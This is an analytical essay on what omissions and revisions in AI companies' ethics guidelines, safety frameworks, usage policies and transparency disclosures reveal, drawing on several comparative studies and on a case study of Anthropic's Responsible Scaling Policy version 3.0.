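The organisations also have different jobs. Governments run police forces, courts and elections, so freedom and democracy are among their ordinary responsibilities. A software company has less reason to mention them, and the one company that mentioned democracy, Unity Technologies, promised only to "not knowingly develop" tools that interfere with it. The guidelines are also written for different readers. Jobin and colleagues found that 24 of their 84 documents addressed people within the issuer's own sphere,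 such as its employees or members. A guideline for a company's engineers will naturally concentrate on what engineers can do.

Companies' omission of contestability is harder to explain in this way. Contestability means that people can challenge a decision an AI system has made about them. It concerns companies' own products, and it costs money because someone has to hear the complaints. Only one of the 12 companies mentions it, compared with 15 of the 28 other organisations. If the type of organisation made no difference, a gap at least this large against companies would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But the study covers 49 principles, so there is a fair chance that at least one would show such a gap by luck. The guidelines were also not a random sample. The gap would be worth testing on a new set of documents.

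Jobin and colleagues found a similar pattern in proposals for making AI transparent. Data protection offices and non-profits were the main advocates of audits, while technical solutions came mostly from the private sector. An audit lets outsiders examine a company, but a technical tool usually lets the company decide what they see. This difference fits the idea that companies avoid promises that would reduce their control. It fits equally well with the idea that companies that employ many engineers think of engineering solutions first.

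Comparing sectors doesn't work when they all share an interest in avoiding a subject. Hagendorff found no guideline, whether from companies, universities or governments, that raised the issue of industry funding for AI research. We can't learn anything about companies from that comparison alone. But he points out that companies pay for a large part of university research on AI, so academics may have had their own reasons for avoiding the subject.

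Even a large difference between sectors supports only a modest conclusion about intent. If companies leave out contestability because it is expensive, they have kept the option of refusing appeals. It doesn't follow that any of them had decided to refuse appeals or was hiding such a decision.

### The word "ethics" at OpenAI

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, studied a single company, OpenAI, over time. They searched 424 articles from its website and 180 of its research publications, dated December 2015 to July 2025, for "ethics" and related words such as "ethical". These words appear in only 16 of the articles (3.8%), and 11 of the 16 use them once. The article that uses them most announces the appointment of a chief compliance officer, whose previous job title at Uber contained the word "ethics". In the articles from 2024 alone, "safe" and "safety"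 appear 687 times and "risk" 386 times. OpenAI tagged 52 research articles on its website "Ethics & Safety", but only 7 of them used the word "ethics" in the text.

Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI "increasingly omits an ethics vocabulary", but their yearly figures don't show a decline. The word "ethics" was rare throughout, appearing 5 times in the web articles from 2019 to 2021 and 11 times in those from 2023 to 2025. Over the same periods, mentions of safety rose from 172 to 1,393, or from about 34 to 127 for each mention of ethics. These are raw counts, which also rise when a company publishes more.

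An article about protecting children or reducing bias deals with an ethical question even if it never uses the word "ethics", so word counts can miss relevant texts. They can also overstate how much a subject is discussed. Mentions of "policy" peaked at 143 in 2017, but OpenAI mostly used the word in a technical sense, for the rule by which a trained system chooses its actions. Wilfley and colleagues caught this by looking at the neighbouring words. They also read the texts that mention ethics and found that most do so in passing.

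The paper interprets OpenAI's infrequent use of ethical language as a sign of ethics-washing, which means using such language to protect a company's reputation without accepting any real constraint. Infrequent use does little to support that charge, which critics could have made with more justification if OpenAI had written about ethics on every page. The paper makes a better argument that talk of safety gives more authority to technical and compliance staff, and less to social scientists and the people AI affects. Testing that would require knowing whom OpenAI hired and consulted, which a word count cannot show.

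Words related to ethics appear in 17.2% of OpenAI's research publications, more than four times the rate for its web articles. Two of the three publications that use them most had co-authors from outside the company, and Wilfley and colleagues suggest that academic partners give OpenAI more reason to discuss ethics explicitly. How often OpenAI mentioned ethics over those ten years varied with whom it was writing for and with, which looks a lot like Huckin's genre-based silence. Wilfley and colleagues did not count the words of any other developer, so their figures can't show whether OpenAI mentions ethics less than its competitors do.

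## Scoring safety frameworks and usage policies against a checklist

A checklist from outside the AI industry can find subjects that every company leaves out, which most surveys of ethics guidelines could not do. Stelling and colleagues took their checklist from older high-risk industries and applied it to twelve AI developers' safety frameworks.

### From a quotation to a score

The 65 criteria fall into four equally weighted parts. Risk identification covers which dangers the company looks for, and risk analysis covers how much risk it will accept and how it will measure that risk. Risk treatment covers safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Each score is 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, and a firm promise scores higher than wording like "we may consider". The researchers scored only the frameworks and left out research papers and reports on individual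 models, partly because large companies publish more of such papers and reports.

One criterion, for example, is an internal process for finding unknown kinds of risk before a model's release. For full marks, a framework must commit to such a process, describe the time, resources and access the testers will get, and explain why they have the right expertise. The closest passage in Amazon's framework describes its network of expert testers as "critical in surfacing early insights into emerging critical capabilities". Stelling and colleagues gave Amazon 10%, because they took this to show awareness that testers may find something new, but not a commitment to look for it.

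This criterion makes up 3.5% of the overall score (70% of a heading worth 20% of a part that is worth 25% of the total). Full marks on it would have raised Amazon's overall score from 18% to about 21%.

The researchers also quoted the same passage under two other criteria, giving Amazon 10% for using outside testers to look for unknown risks and 0% for incorporating the testers' findings into its analysis of how harm could occur. Three low scores therefore come partly from one vague paragraph. The criteria for risk tolerance overlap as well, since a company that sets no numerical limit loses marks on several of them. Counting the zeros among the 780 scores would therefore overstate the number of separate omissions.

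### What most frameworks lack

| Part of the checklist | Anthropic | OpenAI | Median of 12 | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 26% | 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 49% | 35% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 18% | 54% |

Almost every framework, from Anthropic's at 34% to Cohere's at 8%, was weak in four areas:

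- **Unknown risks.** Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for them, and Amazon's 10% was the highest score.
- **Measurable limits on risk.** Meta led with 22%, mainly because it lists outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from scams. xAI gives figures for misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage). No company says what probability of such an outcome it would accept.
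- **Loss of control.** The median score was 6% for measures against AI systems escaping human control. Most frameworks describe research directions instead of safeguards. Google DeepMind, for instance, writes that it is "actively researching approaches".
- **Independent oversight.** The median score for having an executive who oversees risk management was zero. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and all twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

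### What the peer ceiling can rule out

The peer ceiling, which combines the twelve companies' best scores, is three times the median. This matters for judging omissions because a company can't credibly claim that nobody knows how to do what its critics want if a competitor has already committed to it.

The defence is weakest for governance. G42, an Emirati company, scored 90% for having a management committee dedicated to risk, while nine of the others scored zero. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could adopt mature governance practices from other industries but mostly haven't. In risk analysis, where the ceiling is only 39%, suitable methods may not exist yet.

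But a competitor may find the same promise easier to make. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues treat as leaders in model capabilities. A developer whose models are far from any danger threshold gives up little by promising to stop there. The companies' products also differ. Amazon, which runs a large cloud business, described its security measures for nearly three pages and scored 74% on them. Meta, whose flagship models were free to download at the time, scored 10%. The same sentence can also carry greater legal risk for one company than for another, since California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework.

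Comparing similar companies removes many of these differences. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Californian companies that sell chatbots to the public and model access to businesses. Anthropic scored 100% for specifying how often it will test its models, and OpenAI scored zero. OpenAI scored 90% for having a committee that advises management on risk, and Anthropic scored 10%. A framework with the better of the two companies' scores on every governance criterion would score about 60% under Stelling and colleagues' weights, compared with 49% for Anthropic and 35% for OpenAI. Size, products and law do not easily explain those gaps. The remaining 15 points, up to the ceiling of 75%, depend on companies that are less alike.

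Some of these gaps may not matter, because companies can do the same job in different ways. Anthropic has no standing advisory committee, but it has a Responsible Scaling Officer who approves training and deployment decisions, and it scored 75% for that. OpenAI scored zero on having such an officer. Under the peer ceiling, a company counts as incomplete unless it has both a committee and an officer.

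The researchers disclose that their employer, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework. G42 set the ceiling on a few criteria, but the governance ceiling would still be about 70% without it.

Immature science is a plausible explanation for a gap shared by every company only if filling the gap requires a discovery. Loss of control probably does require one, since researchers disagree about what would work. Promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings requires only a decision, so the twelve scores of zero on that item could just as well reflect a shared interest in controlling bad news. The search for unknown risks falls between these two cases. In an earlier version of its framework, OpenAI promised a dedicated team effort to identify new categories of risk, so at least one company once thought it could make that commitment.

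Showing that a promise is possible rules out impossibility as an innocent explanation for its absence. It doesn't show whether the company rejected the promise to keep its options open, left it out on legal advice, or never considered it.

### Which uses companies ban

Usage policies are easier to compare because they consist largely of lists of bans. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) went line by line through the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024 and found 127 distinct bans. He then gave each policy a 1 for every ban it stated in nearly the same words and a 0 for every other ban.

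Of the 30 policies, 26 named misinformation and 21 named child abuse material or other harm to children. Only nine named political content such as campaigning, seven named weapons, and seven named surveillance. All 30 banned illegal content in general, which covers child abuse material, so there is no reason to think that the nine developers that did not mention it meant to allow it.

Klyman suggests that the higher count for misinformation may mean that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. The general ban on illegal content weakens this inference because it covers child abuse material without naming it. Misinformation is often legal, so a developer that wants to ban it has to say so.

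Omissions are more informative when the omitted use is legal. Twenty-two of the 30 policies barred customers from using a model to build a competing service or train other models, while only seven named weapons. Companies can legally compete with a developer or make weapons in many circumstances, so a general ban on illegal use does not explain the difference. The gap suggests that developers paid more attention to protecting their businesses than to weapons, but it is weak evidence that the companies that left weapons out planned to supply arms makers.

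Anthropic and OpenAI, both startups, had a ban on political content, while the large technology companies Amazon, Google and Meta did not. Company size does not explain this pattern, because another 18 developers, most of them small, also had no ban.

A longer list of bans is not necessarily stricter, either. Developers that let anyone download their models listed 24.5 prohibited uses on average, compared with 20 for those that kept control of their models. Klyman notes that developers of downloadable models often cannot enforce a ban against individual users, so adding one may burden them less.

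These counts are out of date because the companies have since changed some of their rules. OpenAI still banned weapons in April 2024, three months after it deleted "military and warfare", so a coder looking only for a weapons ban would have missed the deletion. OpenAI now bars national security uses that it has not reviewed and approved, and Anthropic can agree on different restrictions with some government customers. A coder using Klyman's method would have to record each of these rules as a 1 or a 0, although what an army may do depends on approvals and contracts that are not in the policies.

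Companies still differ over whether customers may use one model's outputs to train another. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors. Meta changed its licence in July 2024 to let users train other models on the outputs of Llama 3.1. Klyman thinks Meta may have wanted to gain market share. Meta stated the permission in the licence, so nobody had to infer its position from the absence of a ban.

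Some developers publish no usage policy for a model. xAI, for example, released Grok-1 under a standard licence with no restrictions on use. Klyman notes that such developers may still require commercial customers to accept restrictions in private contracts, so the public may wrongly believe that anything is allowed.

### What companies do not disclose

A usage policy also contains little information about what customers do. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. A company earned one point per indicator for disclosing a particular piece of information about how it builds its main model, what the model can do, or how people use it.

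The procedure makes a zero more informative than a gap in a policy, because a zero that remains is closer to an unanswered question. Wan and colleagues invited companies to report on every indicator. Seven did, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six. All 13 could then respond to their initial scores. On average, companies clarified or corrected about 19 disclosures, which raised their scores by almost 10 points. For some indicators, a company could earn the point by saying that it did not have the information and naming who did. It could usually also earn the point by explaining that a contract prohibited disclosure. In Dye's model, a manager with bad news could stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news, but here a company with nothing to report could often say so and get credit.

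The average score was just under 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, well ahead of Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Some facts were missing everywhere or almost everywhere:

- No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure the model's abilities.
- No company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its main model.
- Only IBM named the sources of its licensed training data.
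- Ten of the 13 disclosed none of the key information about environmental impact.

All 13 companies published which uses they permit and prohibit. On average, they earned 69% of the points for usage policies but only 25% for data about usage and 29% for the model's impact, a category that includes naming the five largest government contracts. Companies are much readier to publish the rules their customers must follow than information about who those customers are and what they do. Someone who wants to know whether armies use a model will learn more from a list of contracts than from whether the company bans military use.

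IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list. The company earned every point for training data, computing power and the other resources behind its model. Wan and colleagues conclude that companies' own choices are a core reason for the differences in this area. They suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage several developers from discussing training data, and that heavy investment in computing leads some to treat it as a competitive secret. IBM may have had less to lose from disclosure, as it put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million. It also sells mainly to businesses, which may demand more information than consumers do. Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as much on average as those serving both businesses and consumers, but Amazon, which the index puts in the same group as IBM, scored only 39.

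Anthropic and OpenAI, again a closer comparison, got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators. Anthropic alone disclosed enough on 13 of the others, and OpenAI alone on two. Those 13 gaps are the hardest for OpenAI to blame on its industry or type of business.

The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell in 2025. Wan and colleagues describe the fall as a decline in transparency, but its size is hard to interpret because they kept only nine indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and made some of the rest stricter. They also added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which all scored below average. OpenAI fell by 14 points, Meta by 29 and Mistral by 37, but these declines also reflect both less disclosure and more demanding indicators.

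Facts that a company once disclosed and later withheld are better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs reported the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Wan and colleagues contacted more companies than before, but the number willing to submit a report fell from 14 to 7. One company that declined said its team was too busy.

A study can also wrongly record an omission because nobody found the right page. For the six companies that did not submit reports, Wan and colleagues searched both by hand and with an AI agent. On average, the agent found relevant information that the humans overlooked on 13 indicators per company and missed information that they found on eight. It also returned irrelevant material, so experts had to check its results. Scoring was more reliable than searching. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of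 the time, which implies a kappa of roughly 0.75 if both awarded points at the average rate for that stage.

### Who decides what belongs in the document

A low score may reflect a disagreement between the company and whoever wrote the checklist. Cohere's framework excludes nuclear and radiological risks and the risk that models will replicate themselves. Cohere explains that studies of these capabilities are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". Stelling and colleagues scored this explanation 10%. Cohere considered these risks and published its reasons for excluding them, so the omission is poor evidence of concealment, even if a reader thinks Cohere is wrong.

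Rankings also change with the checklist. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a website that scores companies on a wider range of safety practices, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they reward explicit commitments in a framework, while other assessments also count safety research and reports on models. Wan and colleagues, who all work in the United States, acknowledge a similar problem with their own index, since Chinese companies may cooperate with their government in ways the indicators do not capture.

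A company may also follow a practice that its framework does not mention. Anthropic scored zero on looking for unknown risks, although its researchers had described open-ended testing for them in 2022. Stelling and colleagues cite this testing as an example of a practice they could not credit, since it might have been a single experiment that the company later abandoned. They also scored Anthropic's main framework but not the separate compliance framework it published in December 2025, so any promise that appeared only in the compliance framework would count as missing.

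The checklist can also score a company too highly. A company gets credit for having a threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model, and a company that writes an excellent framework can still ignore it. Stelling and colleagues accept both points and add that reasonable people could disagree about whether an ambiguous passage deserves 25% or 50%.

Stelling and colleagues reply that these documents exist partly so that outsiders can hold companies to account, and outsiders can only hold a company to what it wrote. If a company tests for unknown risks every month but never promised to, a regulator, customer or journalist cannot object when it stops. On this view, it is fair to mark a company down for leaving a practice out of its documents, even if it follows that practice. Detailed promises may expose a company to legal liability, but Stelling and colleagues regard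 this as part of the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide.

This is a good defence of the scores as a measure of accountability, but it makes them weaker evidence of intent. A company would get the same zero whether it follows a practice every day but left it out on a lawyer's advice, never thought of the practice, or decided against it.

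## Comparing successive versions of a safety framework

When a company scores zero on a checklist item, earlier versions of its safety framework can show whether it never made the promise or made it and later dropped it. A company that dropped a promise cannot claim that nobody had thought of it. Few readers compare whole versions, and most rely on the company's own account of what it changed, so researchers who compare versions also need to check how complete that account is.

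### From old files to a list of changes

Comparing versions starts with listing them all. Zhu did this for the twelve developers with safety frameworks, checking their framework pages and version histories, then their announcements, and finally the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that keeps dated copies of web pages. Outside trackers could suggest a version to look for, but Zhu did not accept them as proof that it existed. Zhu did not accept a gap in the numbering as proof either, since a company may go straight from 1.1 to 2.

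The researcher then saves each file and calculates its hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even a comma. Hashes let other people confirm that they have the same text, and they show when a company has replaced a file without changing its version number. Zhu found nine such replacements. Most made trivial corrections, such as the spelling of a contributor's name. But by 28 March 2025 Meta had deleted the words "match or" from its description of the models its framework covered, while leaving the file labelled "version 1.1". The framework then applied only to models that exceed the capabilities of existing frontier models.

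Zhu's collection has 43 framework files and 9 companion documents. Seven companies had more than one labelled version, which gives 19 pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced all 710 commitments in 12 of these pairs, including those that companies added.

To align two versions, the researcher matches each commitment in the old text to the passage in the new one that covers the same practice, even if the company has moved, renumbered or reworded it. Before recording a commitment as removed, the researcher also searches companion documents and any section of non-binding recommendations. Sometimes the old text is unavailable. Anthropic's compliance framework lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the company has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosts them, so readers can see what Anthropic says it changed but cannot check it. A commitment may also be missing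 because the company has completed it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes an archive of former safety goals, one of which, on finding weaknesses in the company's own safeguards, was completed in October 2026.

Each old commitment then gets one of five codes: retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated. New ones count as added. A change is material if it alters at least one of these:

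- the scope of the commitment
- the threshold or event that triggers it
- who carries it out
- how strongly the wording binds the company
- what the company will disclose
- what happens after a particular result

Finally, the researcher compares every material change with the company's own account of the revision, which may be a change log, an announcement or a redline (a copy of the text with every edit marked).

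The Midas Project, a watchdog non-profit, runs the AI Policy Watchtower, which continuously logs edits to AI companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones. Zhu credits it with documenting unannounced edits but points out that it does not measure how common they are or report how reliable its judgements are. Open Terms Archive's *GenAI EU* project has recorded the terms of 12 AI services twice a day since November 2025. With records like these, later researchers do not have to depend on whatever the Internet Archive happened to capture.

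### The silent revision rate

Zhu counted a material change as announced if someone who read only the company's account would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. For example, Meta used to promise not to release a model that crossed its high-risk threshold. The change to that promise counts as announced because Meta's change log states that it replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations".

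A company partly announces a change if it names the commitment, or a recognisable group of commitments, without making clear whether the change strengthens or weakens them. Microsoft used to promise a discussion every six months about how to improve its framework, and now promises one at least every twelve months. It described the change as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations".

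A change is silent if the company published an account of the revision that does not mention the change even in general terms. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI added a footnote stating that models derived from one below its "High" danger threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. OpenAI's twelve-item change log does not mention this.

The silent revision rate has two forms:

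strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent changes / all material changes

OpenAI made 42 material changes to its safety framework between the "Beta" version in December 2023 and version 2 in April 2025. It announced 18 of them, partly announced 14 and did not mention 10. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partly announced ones, is 24 / 42, or 57%. The lenient rate, which includes only the changes OpenAI did not mention, is 10 / 42, or 24%.

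| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
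| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver (South Korea), 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

In more than half of the cases counted in the 64%, companies named the right group of commitments but left readers to find the change themselves. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of individual commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

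The other four pairs all belong to xAI, which published no account of any revision and so has no rate. This makes the overall rates look better, because a company that explains nothing is left out of them. If xAI's 88 material changes counted as silent, the strict rate would rise to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

Longer accounts were not much more complete. Companies that listed more separate items tended to have lower strict rates (a rank correlation of −0.58), while the correlation with word count was weaker (−0.24). Eight revisions are too few to establish either relationship, or to show that itemised change logs (61%) do better than prose announcements (70%).

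A redline shows every edit, so it scores zero by definition. To see what a redline adds, Zhu traced Anthropic's revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found five material changes, all visible in the redline, four of which weakened the framework. In the version history on its website, Anthropic described two clarifications, "neither of which significantly change the substance of the policy", and some smaller edits for style and clarity. Someone who read only that summary and the change log would have missed one of the five changes and learned of another without learning whether it strengthened or weakened the framework. The redline shows both edits, but a redline doesn't show whether an edit loosens anything.

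No second person has checked the judgements behind all these figures. Zhu wrote the codebook and settled the disputed codes, and the other coders were all versions of Anthropic's model Claude, which is awkward because Anthropic's two revisions supply 165 of the 392 changes. The models agreed well on which changes were material and how commitments had changed, but less well on what counted as announced. Two models that had not taken part in the earlier coding reached alphas of 0.59 and 0.60 against Zhu's codes, below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667. Nearly all the disagreement was over whether a change was announced or partly announced.

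Zhu's review of 249 disputed entries during the study lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, mostly because 84 changes were reclassified from silent to partly announced. It lowered the strict rate only from 67% to 64%. The lenient rate therefore depends heavily on how specific a mention has to be before it counts. Nobody has calculated the same rates for another industry's safety standards, so it is unclear whether AI companies are unusually bad at announcing changes.

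### Do companies play down what they weaken?

Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments (230 of 306) weakened, removed or relocated them. This share excludes the 173 commitments that companies added, and would fall to 48% if those counted as strengthening. The 75% therefore describes what happened to commitments companies had already made, but it does not show that frameworks became weaker overall. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another. Without these mixed cases, the share is 70%.

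Companies were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. By the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). If all the changes were independent, a gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.022), but many come from the same revision and change log, so this p-value overstates the evidence. Weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions, though four of the eight contain four or fewer strengthenings. The gap is widest in Google DeepMind's version 3.1, where all six weakenings were silent, compared with two of ten strengthenings.

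By the lenient standard, companies left out 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings altogether, so the gap nearly disappears. The rest of the gap comes from vague mentions, like Microsoft's "adjusting". The coders disagreed most about these mentions, so human coders need to confirm the finding.

Even taken at face value, the gap is weak evidence about any single change. The likelihood ratio is 0.70 / 0.52, or about 1.3. In Zhu's data, if a company changed an existing commitment and published an account of the revision, there is a 78% chance that the change weakened the commitment. Learning that the company did not fully announce the change raises that chance only to 82%.

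Zhu considers two explanations from the sociology of organisations. The first is structural secrecy, Diane Vaughan's term from her study of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. In a large organisation, specialists each see their own part of the work, and nobody sees how many small departures from the rules have accumulated. On this account, the people who write a change log would describe the revision by theme, as they understood it, and overlook individual commitments that changed under each theme. This fits the large share of changes that were only partly announced, but it predicts that the writers would overlook strengthened commitments as often as weakened ones.

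The other explanation is decoupling. John Meyer and Brian Rowan, and later Nils Brunsson, described organisations that keep the formal structures they show to outsiders separate from what they do. Of the two theories, only decoupling predicts the gap, because a company like this would advertise its new committees and reports and say less about the rules it had relaxed.

Decoupling still does not require an intent to hide anything. Enthusiasm for the new measures, Zhu's reason for not inferring intent, would produce much the same gap. Neither explanation fits perfectly, because both suggest that companies should announce additions most reliably, yet 62% of additions were silent by the strict standard. Perhaps a company announces a new kind of report without listing each promise that comes with it.

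A company trying to conceal weakenings would probably omit the most embarrassing ones, but OpenAI's list of changes included a clause that lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable protections. That clause was bound to attract attention, though, so listing it shows little about how OpenAI treated changes that fewer people would notice.

### Anthropic's version 3.0

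The largest revision of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 replaced version 2.2.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. If a model in training became capable enough to need tighter security than Anthropic had in place, the company would pause training until it met the higher standard. If it could not adequately secure an existing model even with interim measures, it would delete the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The company said it expected to need such steps rarely.

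Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promised to delay development in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched.

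Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons in an announcement. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For instance, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but laboratory trials of the real risk took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. The company had hoped that clear thresholds would persuade governments and rivals to act, but ambiguous results made a weak case for action. Meanwhile, the federal government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to meet the highest security requirements alone, since the research organisation RAND had called the top level of its own security standard "currently not possible".

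Anthropic added in the policy that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who followed the company closely saw the change as a broken promise, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything.

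How much Anthropic deleted depends on how binding the old promise was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this impression. A critic replied in a comment that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind them.

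*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's comparison of the two versions for the research organisation GovAI, supports part of each side's case. The old policy had an escape clause for cases where competitors lacked equivalent safeguards, but it was in a footnote, and Anthropic had not corrected people who thought the commitment was unconditional. Williams and Freund had already doubted that the company would pause. They worry that it is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other developers will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises. On balance, they still prefer an honest deletion to a promise the company would not keep.

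Anthropic said it dropped its promise to pause so that it could continue if its rivals did, so readers don't have to infer this motive from the omission. It also described an alternative it had rejected. Because it had never defined its higher levels of safeguards in detail, it could have kept the promise and defined them in ways that were easy to meet. That option would have appealed to a company that mainly wanted to conceal a retreat.

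The deletion is weaker evidence that Anthropic planned to press ahead regardless of the danger. Williams and Freund note that the company did not lower any of its existing safeguards. In version 3.1, it clarified that it could still pause development whenever it thought a pause appropriate. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Although pausing releases does not mean pausing training, the decision shows that the company had not ruled out costly delays when it dropped the promise.

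The announcement was much less complete about the rest of the revision. Of the 86 material changes, Zhu found that Anthropic announced 28, partly announced 31 and did not mention 27. One of the unmentioned changes was the removal of the list of capabilities that might require stronger safeguards. In version 2.2, its only entry was the ability to enhance or automate sophisticated and destructive cyberattacks. Williams and Freund noticed that the new policy no longer referred to cyber operations or to radiological and nuclear risks, and did not explain why. They suggest that Anthropic may no longer consider these risks likely to cause a catastrophe. If so, this was an ordinary decision about scope that Anthropic could have announced in one sentence.

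One partly announced change ended a rule about when to test models. Anthropic used to require a preliminary check of whether a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully assessed. One sign was a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. The announcement includes the new schedule, a risk report every three to six months, but omits the removal of the fourfold trigger.

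Zhu's standard for "announced" can also be generous. Zhu counts the removal of the promise to delete model weights as announced because Anthropic wrote that it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments", though the announcement never mentions deleting weights. Zhu had at first coded this change as partly announced.

In version 3.0, Anthropic also promises to record differences from the previous version in the change log. The log's entry for version 3.0 describes it as a comprehensive rewrite and links to the announcement. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions, but not for this one. An ordinary explanation is that a redline of a complete rewrite would mark nearly every line and help nobody. A table matching old commitments with new ones would have been more useful, and Zhu's comparison, which starts from 69 commitments in version 2.2, shows that it was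 feasible. Anthropic has published a redline with every version since, and its *Risk Report* (2026), released in August, has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report.

Comparing only versions 2.2 and 3.0 would also miss an earlier change. In version 1.0, Anthropic committed to pausing the scaling of its models, or delaying their deployment, whenever its safety procedures fell behind. Version 2.0, from October 2024, let executives approve interim measures instead. In the change log for that version, Anthropic said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Zhu codes this as a silent weakening. Anthropic could reply that the interim measures had to give the same level of assurance, and that version 2.2 still contained a promise to pause training. But Anthropic had removed the unconditional wording more than a year before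 the controversy over version 3.0.

### Lost details at Google DeepMind and xAI

When Stelling and colleagues compared revisions by Google DeepMind and xAI, they also found that some commitments had weakened "without clear justification". Zhu later checked such changes against the original documents.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework set a threshold for models that speed up AI research. A model crossed it if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. The company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions in version 3.0, from September 2025, under which the model must have "been used" to accelerate progress substantially from "historical rates".

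Zhu emphasises the loss of the number, but the old wording gave the doubling only as an example, introduced by "e.g." The removal of the word "can" may matter more. A model used to cross the threshold as soon as it was able to speed up research that much, but now somebody must already have used it to do so. Both changes make the threshold harder to reach or to check, so "sharpened" describes this definition poorly, even if it suits others.

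In the same revision, Google DeepMind replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function" and stopped listing the information it would use to monitor models after release. It also added a provision that lets it consider how much risk its model adds beyond the risk competitors' models already pose. A wish to shorten the text might explain the first two changes, but not the third, which adds words and gives the company a new reason to deploy.

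In August 2025, xAI dropped its commitment to have outside experts test its safeguards and used weaker wording about who would do the testing. In June 2026, it dropped one of its numerical conditions for deploying a model, a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK, and replaced it with a general description of how it judges risk. The numerical condition was easy to check but offered little protection, because a model could meet it while being dishonest in almost half of cases.

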